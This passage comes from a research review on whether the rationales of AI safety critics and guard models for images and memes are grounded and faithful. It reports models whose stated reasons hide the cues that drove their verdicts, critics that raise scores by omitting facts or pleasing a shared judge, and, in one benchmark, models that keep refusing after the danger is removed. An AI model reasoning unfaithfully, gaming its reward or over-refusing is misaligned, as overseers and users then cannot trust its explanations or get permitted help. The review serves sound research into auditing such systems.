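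Plain GRPO made the verdicts almost seven points more accurate but made the descriptions worse on every dataset, by at most 2.1 points. This decline fits the concern about GuardReasoner-VL's reward, which also doesn't depend on the rationale's content. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger side effect in a model trained on spatial puzzles. Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, the model's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of answers that contradicted the accompanying reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

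TCG-RL raised the Harm-C visual evidence score from 73.3% to 94.5% and was as accurate as Thyme on average. About half of the improvement comes from adding the grounding score to the reward, and the rest comes from the comparison with the reference. The attribution score improved much less, and on Harm-P it rose only from 76.6% to 76.8%.

### Scoring well by saying less

A critic can also raise its visual evidence score by leaving things out. "A soldier is holding a rifle" scores 100%, although it doesn't explain why the picture is safe. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise reporting the average length of the text next to the score. In their tests, answers from the model InstructBLIP scored 0.895 on average when they mentioned one object and 0.662 when they mentioned ten.

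Wang and colleagues describe TCG-RL's rationales as more concise, but their results don't include the number of facts per rationale. If a rationale has 12 facts and three are false, deleting those three raises the share that are true from 75% to 100%, which helps the reader. Deleting every fact that might be wrong also gives 100%, but it may remove true ones that explain the verdict.

In one of the paper's own examples, a meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach and captions saying that it's time for his medicine and that it kills the virus. Thyme misidentified the bottle as cough drops and classified the meme as harmless. TCG-RL's model correctly classified it as harmful, but its rationale mentions only "a political figure and a product" and a risk of misinformation about the virus. A moderator would not learn from this rationale that the product is bleach, which is what makes the meme dangerous.

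Work on text gives more reason to suspect this effect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers added a term that grows with the number of correct facts, but this can reward padding. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one model identified him as an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law. They therefore added a third term, which rewards answers that another model prefers to a reference answer. TCG-RL's reward has no term for detail or relevance.

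Even the fuller reward may not be enough. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied five factuality methods, including Chen and colleagues', to the same 8-billion-parameter model. With few exceptions, the methods did not significantly improve the model's results. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, so it wasn't a full test. But 36% of the biographies it produced contained correct but irrelevant claims. The choice of judge also affected scores more than any training method did.

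### Checking the judge

Wang and colleagues don't report comparing their judges with human raters. For the visual evidence score, they rely on a method that Jing and colleagues validated on everyday photographs with older models. The best verifier in that study was correct about 85% of the time. The overall score had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, which is much better than other automatic measures but still only moderate.

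Suppose a verifier is right 85% of the time on true and false facts alike. If a share p of the facts is true, the measured score is

0.85p + 0.15(1 − p).

A perfect rationale would then score 85%, and a measured score of 73.3% would mean about 83% of the facts were true. Qwen3-VL-32B is probably a better verifier, but nobody has measured how much better it is on memes. In one published example, the image is too blurred for Wang and colleagues to read the dialogue, so they accept the verifier's answer.

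Qwen3-VL-32B is also one of the five models tested, and it had the highest direct-reasoning score on three of the four datasets. This may be because it describes memes more accurately than the others, or because it tends to agree with its own descriptions.

Sharing a judge is a bigger problem for TCG-RL, because the training reward uses the same scoring procedure as the final test. Training can raise the score by teaching the model to describe images accurately, but also by teaching it to make the sort of statement that this particular verifier accepts.

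Kancheti and colleagues avoided this by training with a Qwen judge and testing with GPT-5.4. Their method treats grounding as a requirement, with a target of 95% for the share of visual sentences that are correct. After each batch, the weight on grounding changes by

0.05 × (0.95 − the batch's average grounding score),

so it rises until the model meets the target. Only answers with the right conclusion count towards the average. Otherwise the model could meet the target with well-described wrong answers. GPT-5.4's grounding score rose from 72.7% with plain GRPO to 86.0%, and accuracy rose by two points.

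This makes it more plausible that part of TCG-RL's gain is real. But the task was spatial reasoning, and this score also doesn't measure how much the model leaves out. Researchers could test the gain with little effort by rescoring TCG-RL's rationales with a judge from another company and having people check a few hundred of the facts.

### What the attribution score counts

The score's formula counts over-flagging and under-flagging only when the verdict is wrong, so a critic could improve two of the score's three parts by judging more accurately, even if its explanations got no better. Wang and colleagues calculate each rate over "the corresponding subset" but don't say exactly which memes that includes.

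The instructions to the judge are stricter than the formula. The judge, a language model the paper doesn't name, sees the rationale but not the image, and must assume that every visual statement is true. It should report over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation, so many false alarms don't count as errors.

A rationale counts as under-flagging only if it mentions something clearly harmful and then explains it away, so a rationale that misses a slur entirely doesn't count. ZoomEye on Qwen3.5-27B had a perfect under-flagging score on all four datasets, although its verdicts were right only 45% to 52% of the time.

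The judge's instructions explicitly exclude overlooked harm, which weakens the paper's conclusion that models are more likely to invent harm than to overlook it. The pattern also reverses on MAMI, where the three newer models made more under-flagging than over-flagging errors with direct reasoning.

Mis-attribution is the most useful part of the score because it concerns the reasons given for correct verdicts. In direct reasoning on Harm-P, the three newer models named the right type of target 64% to 80% of the time. But about 56% of the harmful memes in that test set target individuals, so always answering "individual" would also score fairly high.

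The scores on PrideMM are lower, at 55% to 67%. This may be partly because the printed instructions require the judge to identify who or what the meme targets, while the correct answer in the dataset is the meme's stance.

### Asking for the evidence

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026), a benchmark from August, compares a model's account of the evidence with a reference answer, so leaving out an important fact lowers the score. It tests assistants that answer users' requests about images, rather than critics that moderate content. In one example, the image shows two household products that are dangerous to mix, and the user asks whether combining them would work better. The model needs both the image and the question to recognise the danger.

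The benchmark has 1,181 such cases. The model first responds to the user normally. In response to a separate request, it then has to report the evidence in the text, the evidence in the image, how the two combine, and what a safe response would be. It also has to identify the source of the risk, such as an object, a scene or words in the image. GPT-5.4 grades each of the four parts of the report as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the evidence score is the average of the four grades.

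The table gives the average results for 11 models.

| Part of the report | Correct | Partly correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence in the text | 52.0% | 38.9% | 71.4% |
| Evidence in the image | 54.9% | 32.4% | 71.1% |
| How text and image combine | 21.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| What a safe response would be | 34.9% | 32.4% | 51.1% |

The models were much better at finding the two products than at explaining why the question made them dangerous. The result for memes was similar, where models made more errors about how things were related than about the things themselves.

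Li and Liu also compared the evidence reports with the normal responses. Across 12,459 results, the model made the right safety decision with mostly correct evidence in 9.8% of cases. In another 29.8%, the decision was right but the report missed something important or misidentified the source of the risk. In a further 16.2%, the evidence was mostly correct but the decision was wrong, so recognising a danger when asked about it didn't guarantee a safe response to the user.

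Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest evidence score, at 75.1%. It also had the highest share of cases, at 15.2%, in which a model made the right decision, named the right source of risk and got all four parts fully correct.

EviSafe's judge has the opposite limitation to the one used for memes, because it is given the reference evidence but not the image. A model that reports both products and adds a third that isn't in the picture might therefore not lose any marks. GPT-5.4 is the judge and also wrote the reference evidence, and 1,136 of the 1,181 cases entered the benchmark without a full human review. Li and Liu checked the grading on 200 results and found that GPT-5.4 agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of the decisions, 88.0% of the risk sources and 84.3% of the evidence grades.

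The benchmark also includes 2,452 altered cases, many of which remove the danger, for example by changing the question so that the user no longer wants to mix the products. The 11 models handled 30.4% to 58.4% of the pairs of original and harmless cases correctly, warning or refusing in the first and helping in the second. They failed for different reasons. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, a ByteDance model, recognised the danger in only 37.0% of the originals, but it helped in 96.4% of the harmless versions of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the danger in 77.9% of the originals, but in a quarter of those cases it kept warning or refusing after the danger was removed.

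## Did the stated reason decide the verdict?

A rationale can describe the photograph of the soldier correctly and still have nothing to do with why the critic rated the photograph safe. The critic that had learned to answer "safe" whenever a picture showed bare hills could write that the rifle points at the ground, and a judge that checks each fact against the picture would mark that rationale fully correct.

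Work on vision-language models doesn't always distinguish groundedness from faithfulness. *Journey Before Destination* uses "visual faithfulness" for whether each step of reasoning matches the image, which is groundedness as defined earlier. In one of its examples, the reasoning matches the image but ends in a wrong answer, which shows why the difference matters. In this report, a faithful rationale is still one that reflects what caused the verdict.

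To test whether the stated reason decided the verdict, researchers have to change the rationale, the picture or the model's internal state and see whether the verdict changes. Most of these experiments use general-purpose models. The few on guard models suggest that the verdict seldom depends on which rationale the guard writes, but they don't show whether it depends on something all its rationales have in common.

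### What the order of writing settles

LlavaGuard gives its verdict before it writes the reason, so the written reason can't have caused the verdict. It might still describe the cause accurately. If the position of the rifle decided the verdict, the internal vectors that carried this information are still available when the model writes its explanation. But nothing in LlavaGuard's training rewards it for reporting the actual cause. It learns to imitate reasons that Llava-34B wrote to fit a human label, and Llava-34B had no information about how LlavaGuard reaches its verdicts.

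When a critic writes its reasoning before its verdict, the order is only weak evidence that the reasoning decided the verdict. The model may have already settled on its conclusion, in which case *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the reasoning "post-hoc". GuardReasoner-VL still has the picture in its input when it reaches the verdict, so it could use the picture and ignore the 200 or so tokens of reasoning it has just written.

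The critic's written reason can influence its verdict and still leave out what led to it. For example, the bare hills may lead the critic to write "the setting is calm and controlled", and that sentence may lead it to answer "safe". The reason then influences the verdict but doesn't mention the hills. We therefore need to test both whether the text influenced the verdict and whether it names the factors behind the verdict. Lanham and colleagues similarly warn that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

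### Writing the rationale again

A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so running it again on the same input usually gives a different rationale. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports running the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL five times on each input and comparing the verdicts in pairs. Two rationales for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of pairs for text and 7.8% for images. The length of the rationale was almost uncorrelated with whether the verdict was right (−0.03). In a similar test on a text guard, Na found that a majority vote over several rationales changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs.

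Both papers suggest that the guard has effectively decided before it writes, but the numbers fit another reading equally well. The five rationales may be worded differently but all contain the observation that decides the verdict. If each one notes that the soldier is on patrol and isn't threatening anyone, that observation could produce a verdict of "safe" all five times. Telling the two readings apart would require changing the content of the rationale while keeping the picture the same.

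Na supports the first reading by arguing that reasoning can't correct many mistakes if it nearly always agrees with the guard's initial verdict, the one it would give from the input alone. This is true, but resampling doesn't measure that agreement, because it only compares verdicts given after reasoning. If a guard's initial verdict on the soldier were "unsafe" because of the rifle, and every rationale reversed it by mentioning the checkpoint, the final verdict would be the same in every sample even though the reasoning had decided it each time.

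A more direct test is to compare verdicts with and without reasoning. One of Kazemi Rad and colleagues' text guards reasons mainly about hard cases, and late in training, reasoning changed 40% of the verdicts it was used on. This shows that a guard's reasoning can strongly affect its verdicts, though it is little evidence about GuardReasoner-VL.

The disagreements that resampling does produce are more informative than the agreements. Once GuardReasoner-VL has written its rationale, it is almost certain of its verdict, so when one picture gets both verdicts, the difference almost certainly comes from the rationales. If a picture has a probability p of being rated unsafe, two runs disagree with probability

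2 × p × (1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. An average of 7.8% could mean that every picture has about a 4% chance of an odd verdict. It could also mean that the verdict is fixed for 84% of pictures and a coin toss for the other 16%. In that case the rationale would settle the doubtful pictures, which are the ones where a moderator most needs an explanation. The published average doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

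The guard's low attention to the image at the verdict is also compatible with a verdict that rests on the written description.

### Cutting the rationale short or replacing it

Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests that interfere with the reasoning itself. They used a 175-billion-parameter text model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.

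The table gives their results for four of the eight sets. Each of the two scores is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where they cut or altered the reasoning. A score of 0 means no answer changed.

| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 points |
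| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 points |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. The LogiQA row is the most relevant to guards because the reasoning often changed the answer, yet accuracy barely improved. So the finding that reasoning adds little to a guard's accuracy doesn't show that the guard ignores its reasoning.

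Reasoning might also help a model in ways that a reader can't see. The extra tokens might give the model more time to compute, or its wording might encode information that a reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues found evidence against both possibilities. Accuracy didn't improve when they replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, and it stayed about the same when they paraphrased the reasoning.

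Chegini and colleagues ran the cutting test on a text guard and gave the example of a harmless message that the guard rated unsafe only after writing some of its reasoning. For that message, at least, the verdict wasn't settled at the start.

Removing a model's reasoning and replacing it measure different things, because a model can evidently reach the same answer without its own reasoning and still change its answer when given different reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on five text models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When they removed the reasoning and left an ellipsis in its place, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer had more effect. In a task about spotting anachronisms, this changed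 more than half of every model's answers, although the models' own reasoning helped them least on that task.

Suppose someone edits the rationale about the soldier to say that he is threatening a shopkeeper, and the guard model switches to "unsafe". This shows that the model's verdict responds to what the rationale says, but not that the model needed the original rationale to reach "safe". To test that, the experimenter would also have to delete the rationale and check whether the model still answers "safe".

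A replacement rationale can also work for the wrong reason, because a rationale usually reveals the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of the larger GuardReasoner-VL, about recoloured objects in 50 photographs. Marks on the image and a hint in the text pointed to the same wrong answer. They then inserted different texts before the model's answer.

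| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| The model's own misled rationale | 3 |
| Its rationale from the picture without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the picture without cues | 38 |
| Its rationale from the picture without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The bare answer did better than the full rationale, and the rationale without the answer barely helped, so the reasoning seems to matter less than the first three rows suggest. But the edited rationales were mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, so this doesn't prove that specific visual reasons would also have been useless.

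A guard's rationale often ends with a conclusion such as "so the request is harmful". A fair test would remove that conclusion, change one fact that matters to the rule, such as where a rifle points, and compare the effect on the verdict with the effect of changing a fact that doesn't matter. Neither of the papers that resampled a guard's rationales includes such a test.

### Changing the picture

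Another approach is to edit the picture and not constrain what the model writes. This also works for critics that give their verdict before their explanation.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, started from about 3,400 photographs and used an AI image editor to make about 5,300 test cases, removing a single object in each. They ran eight open vision-language models on the original and the edited version, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

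shift = ½ × Σ |p(answer | original) − p(answer | edited)|, summed over the answers.

They also checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what influences the answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it shifts the answer more. The table gives the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object, averaged over the eight models. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

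| Test | Answer first | Reason first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about photographs (A-OKVQA) | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Whether a sentence fits a photograph (SNLI-VE) | 0.264 | 0.129 |

Explanations written after the answer tracked its causes better than explanations written before it, for every model and on both tests. The gap remained when Menzat and colleagues looked only at cases where both orders gave the same answer. One possible reason for the gap is that models describe more of the scene, including irrelevant objects, when they reason first. LlavaGuard writes its rationale after its verdict, so the rationale can't influence the verdict, but that order is not a disadvantage for tracking the verdict's causes.

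All four correlations are weak. The models often left out an object whose removal shifted the answer a lot, and mentioned others whose removal hardly changed it. The measure is also generous, because it counts any mention of an object, even if the model doesn't give it as a reason. For example, it would count the hills in "A soldier stands in front of some hills."

Image editing adds noise. When the team told the image editor to leave the picture unchanged, one model still changed its answer in 3.6% of cases when it answered before reasoning and 8.0% when it reasoned first. Removing an object raised these rates to 9.4% and 13.8%. A changed verdict on one image is therefore poor evidence about whether the stated reason decided the verdict, and the test needs many images.

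Piao and colleagues' edited pairs, in which a weapon is replaced with a camera, would be good for testing a safety critic this way. But to detect the critic that relies on bare hills, an experimenter would have to think of removing them.

### Planting a cue

Experimenters can avoid guessing what caused a model's answer by adding a cause themselves. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this approach on text models. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. Cues like this changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

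Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the method to vision-language models in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They prefer it to editing the rationale, partly because edited text differs from anything the model would write, and partly because a hidden factor could drive both the rationale and the answer.

Their main test has 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. They tried three cues in the text and three in the image:

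- In the text, they added a hint ("According to me, the answer is (A)"), put asterisks around one option, or swapped the order of the options.
- In the image, they wrote a hint on the picture, thickened one of the boxes, or swapped the objects' left and right positions.

Each question came in two versions, with the cue favouring the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. If a model's answer followed the cue both times, GPT-4.1 classified the rationale as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or leaving it out. Only rationales that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

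Models that had learned to reason by copying examples, and models with no special training in reasoning, almost never reported following a cue. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning reported this much more often, but mainly for cues in the text. Even these models practically never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object, although both affected their answers.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when using it seems reasonable. They tested this on two older image collections that also contain misleading patterns. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether a person is blond, and blond hair is more common among the women. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most birds appear against a matching background. The table shows how much accuracy fell when following the pattern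 gave the wrong answer, and how often the rationale cited the pattern as a reason.

| Model | CelebA: fall in accuracy | Admitted using gender | Waterbirds: fall in accuracy | Admitted using background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3 points | 0% | 32 points | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 10 points | 0% | 23 points | 88% |
| QVQ 72B | 8 points | 1% | 34 points | 88% |
| o4-mini | 7 points | 0% | 11 points | 87% |
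| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 points | 0% | 7 points | 70% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because if accuracy falls by only three points, gender probably made no difference to most of the answers, and it was correct to leave it out of those rationales. But this can't explain the whole contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost seven points on Waterbirds and cited the background as a reason 70% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B lost ten points on CelebA and never cited gender as a reason. Many of the rationales did mention the person's gender, but not as a reason for the answer.

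This pattern is a problem for moderation because the causes an auditor most wants to find are the ones that look unreasonable. A critic might cite a visible weapon without mentioning that it also relied on a soldier's skin colour.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also found a failure that is easier to spot, "inconsistent" reasoning, in which the model argues towards the right answer and then abruptly gives the other one. In one case, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such a mismatch, which Wang, Chu and colleagues also look for in guards, shows that something other than the stated reasons affected the answer. It was more common when the cue contradicted the right answer, so it could serve as a warning sign even if nobody knows what the cue is. But it was less common with cues in the image, which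 the models also mentioned least.

A model can mention a misleading cue in its rationale and still follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures of coloured polygons that it could answer correctly without cues. When they added misleading marks to the image, the model followed them on 44 pictures, and 40 of those rationales didn't mention the marks. When they added a misleading text hint as well, the model answered wrongly on 49 pictures, but only six rationales mentioned neither cue. Judged only by how many errors came with no mention of a cue, the model had become much more open, even though it made more errors.

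Of the 49 rationales that accompanied wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text hint and eight mentioned the marks. Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't improve its accuracy. On 40 of the pictures, this instruction cut silent errors from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues on 39.

Newer commercial models also follow misleading cues, but they differ greatly in how often their rationales mention them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and mentioned them in none of those 19 rationales. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 19 of 21 and mentioned them in 15 of the 19. These samples are too small to rank the models.

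Someone could run a similar test on a safety critic by stamping "approved by moderators" on a set of unsafe images. The result would apply only to that cue, because a critic that cites the stamp as a reason for its verdict could still rely on bare hills in an image without mentioning them.

### Reading the verdict before the reason

If a model's answer is settled before it starts to write, its internal vectors should already encode that answer. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple formula that predicts the final answer from those vectors.

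Cox and colleagues read the model's vector for each example at the last token before the reasoning begins. They averaged the vectors for examples that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". A new example is scored by how closely its own vector points in the resulting direction.

The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the task. Its AUC, where 50% is chance, was between 99.3% and 99.8% in all five models for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable, but between 69% and 88% for logical deduction. Reasoning helped much more with logical deduction, so in that task the models were probably still working out the answer as they wrote. Of the four tasks, judging social behaviour is the closest to moderation, and writing reasons changed accuracy least there.

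A probe might predict a model's answer by picking up a feature of the question that correlates with the answer, rather than the model's decision. Cox and colleagues therefore added the probe's direction to the models' internal vectors while the models wrote. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size, and the models often came up with reasons for the new answers. One model supported its changed answer by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the answer didn't follow from them.

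When the answer doesn't follow from the stated facts, the steering must have affected it by some route other than the written argument. But the false claim about Messi does support the altered answer. Because the steering continued throughout the reasoning, it may have produced the false claim first, and that claim may then have led to the answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report similar results for reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could sometimes detect its decision about whether to call an outside tool. Steering changed that decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the models often justified the change in their reasoning.

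There is less evidence from guards. Na trained a probe on a text guard's internal vector at the point of the verdict, then applied it to vectors from earlier in the rationale. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 67% both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard reaches its verdict before it writes the reasoning.

The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. The first reading comes from an early token in the rationale, not from before the rationale began. A confidence of 67% is also low for a guard whose own verdict scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so the probe seems to miss much of what the guard has settled on by the end. An average can also stay flat while individual cases move in opposite directions. Na doesn't report how often the early reading matched the guard's final verdict, which would be more useful. The published probe for GuardReasoner-VL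 reads its vector only at the verdict, which is too late to show when the verdict formed.

### A reason written only on request

A guard that can decide without writing its reasons could save time by writing them only when somebody asks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter guard called LR-GUARD that does this. It checks only text prompts, but the same design could work for images.

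LR-GUARD learns from ARBITER, a guard by the same team, which writes out its full reasoning before its verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes how ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, then a deliberation that weighs the two. LR-GUARD replaces these three texts with 32 special tokens, eight for each case and sixteen for the deliberation. It processes all 32 in one pass before giving its verdict.

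LR-GUARD uses two low-rank adapters on the same frozen model. The first produces the verdict. If someone requests an explanation, the second turns the stored internal states into text. Training rewards the second adapter for reproducing what ARBITER wrote about the same prompt. On one test set, LR-GUARD's F1 was 88.9% and ARBITER's was 89.1%. LR-GUARD took 0.5 seconds per prompt, or 2.8 seconds with an explanation, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER.

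The reconstructed texts closely resemble ARBITER's in meaning, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1. One annotator compared the two guards' texts on 100 prompts. The reconstruction kept the essential reasoning of the safe case in 89% of them, the unsafe case in 95%, the deliberation in 84%, and all three in 72%. The reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85%.

These figures show that someone who requests a reason will usually get roughly what ARBITER would have written, but not that LR-GUARD reached its verdict that way. ARBITER's text is another model's reasoning, and nobody has established that it explains even ARBITER's own verdicts. The second adapter also has access to the stored representation of the prompt, so it could write a convincing analysis of the prompt without using the 32 tokens. In the 15% of cases where the deliberation reaches a different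 conclusion from the verdict, it can't correctly explain the verdict.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the 32 tokens affect the verdict by replacing the internal states at those positions with states from another prompt of similar length. The guard's confidence in the correct label rose on average when the other prompt had the same correct label, and generally fell when it had the opposite one. The tokens therefore influence the verdict, but they might carry little more than a general signal of "harmful" or "harmless".

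The same swap could test the explanations if, after replacing the states, the researchers generated the reconstructed text as well as the verdict. If both changed to match the other prompt, the text would at least draw on the states that influence the verdict. If the verdict changed but the text still described the original prompt in the same way, the second adapter would be generating the text from the prompt. The published experiment measures only the change in the guard's confidence.

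## What can a person safely do with the explanation?

A person can safely use an explanation as a list of claims to check. If it says that the soldier's rifle points at the ground, a moderator can quickly check that against the photograph, then check the policy to see whether a rifle's direction matters. Neither check shows whether this detail determined the verdict, and no moderator has time to test that by rerunning the critic on edited pictures for every item in the queue. People also treat an explanation as a reason to accept the verdict, and experiments show that this can lead them to accept wrong verdicts.

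Even the list of claims is useful only to someone who looks at the picture. If a platform had its staff read the critic's description to spare them disturbing images, they couldn't tell whether the critic had invented an ambulance. When general-purpose models explained memes, the image didn't support about a quarter of their descriptive statements.

### What LlavaGuard's reviewers agreed with

Helff et al. asked three colleagues to review LlavaGuard's answers for 105 images each, from several public collections of real and AI-generated pictures. The reviewers agreed with 88% of the verdicts, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales.

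Each reviewer saw the image with LlavaGuard's complete answer and marked the whole answer correct or incorrect. Choosing "correct" brought up the next image, while choosing "incorrect" opened three more menus where they could mark the verdict, the category and the rationale separately.

This design makes agreement easy, because reviewers saw LlavaGuard's verdict without first having to commit to their own. A reviewer who accepted the verdict and only skimmed the rationale would presumably count as agreeing with both. The 81% therefore measures plausibility, or how often reviewers who had already seen the verdict found nothing to object to.

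It provides less evidence about the other three properties. The reviewers could see the picture, so they might well have noticed if a rationale mentioned an ambulance that wasn't there, but they didn't have to check each statement. The description of the study doesn't mention showing them the policy, and without it they could only judge whether a rationale matched their own idea of safety. They couldn't judge faithfulness at all, since they would have given the highest rating to a critic that relied on bare hills but wrote sensibly about rifles.

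The reviewers rejected 12% of the verdicts and 19% of the rationales, so in at least 7% of the answers they accepted the verdict but rejected the reason for it. This share may differ for images that LlavaGuard flags. Helff and colleagues picked the images at random, and LlavaGuard rates 98.5% of ImageNet safe, so the sample may include few explanations of why an image is unsafe, which are the ones moderators and users would read.

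### When a convincing reason is wrong

An early experiment on this used GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why the same tweet was not, so one of the two explanations always supported the wrong answer. They recruited 2,400 people online to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the tweets' average ratings for the shorter of two styles of explanation.

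| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One-sided explanations moved hatefulness ratings by up to half a point, and showing both sides cancelled the effect. Arguments that hateful tweets were harmless lowered the ratings by 0.39, even though readers scored those arguments only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

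Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure probably overstates the explanations' effect. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three new raters differed from the majority of three earlier raters who had seen no explanation. The original annotators had disagreed on half of these tweets, so some majorities would have changed even without explanations. The shifts in the averages are better evidence of the explanations' effect.

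A newer experiment deliberately included errors in the AI's advice. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social media site and asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on it. Each person reviewed 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law an illegal post broke. One group worked without AI. The second saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, which is how a safety critic presents its answer. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

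Both groups with AI help received correct assistance on one illegal post and incorrect assistance on the other. When the assistance was wrong, the second group saw an incorrect provision with a rationale, and the third group saw stronger arguments for that provision than for the alternatives.

| What people saw | Chose the right law when the AI was right | Chose the right law when the AI was wrong |
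| --- | --- | --- |
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second is unlikely to be. People took longer to decide with the arguments for and against. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with them and 204 seconds with the single suggestion. These figures compare two kinds of AI help, so they don't show whether either is better than no help.

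People often recovered from the AI's mistake when it suggested an irrelevant law, but much less often when it suggested a law similar to the correct one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. If the same holds for image critics, a rationale that slightly misstates the weapons rule is more dangerous than one that cites an irrelevant rule, such as the one on animal cruelty.

The participants also had to write their own reasons for reporting a post. The detailed results show no reliable difference in the quality of these reasons between the three groups, even where participants made better choices. According to the abstract, however, the single suggestion can make the reasons worse.

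Professional moderators seem harder to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 800 posts without explanations, 800 with a generic statement of the rule and 800 with structured explanations. The structured explanations were coloured tags marking, for example, one phrase as the target and another as a dehumanising comparison. To imitate a model's mistakes, the team included harmless posts presented as violations (10%) and hateful posts with the wrong explanation (another 10%). The moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly on either kind.

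These moderators may have resisted, unlike the participants in the other two studies, because they knew their policy well, only had to decide whether a post broke it, and saw tags, which contain no argument to persuade them. It may also have mattered that people wrote most of the tags, because the best available model's structured explanations were too poor to use. The result is encouraging about the format, but it doesn't show that moderators would resist a fluent paragraph from a safety critic.

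All three experiments used text. Explanations of pictures could be easier or harder to judge, since a reviewer can quickly check whether a photograph shows a rifle but may find it harder to dismiss a suggestion about what a stranger in it intends.

### What the Digital Services Act asks for

A user whose picture is removed is in a weaker position than a moderator, because the explanation may be the only information they have. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates what that explanation must contain, and the EU's legal database lists the act as in force (EUR-Lex, 2026).

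Under Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a hosting service must give users a statement of reasons when it stops payments or suspends accounts, as well as when it removes or demotes content. The statement is due by the time the restriction starts, if the service has the user's contact details. Deceptive bulk advertising is exempt. An image that passes needs no statement, so the law gives a platform no reason to write a rationale for everything it checks.

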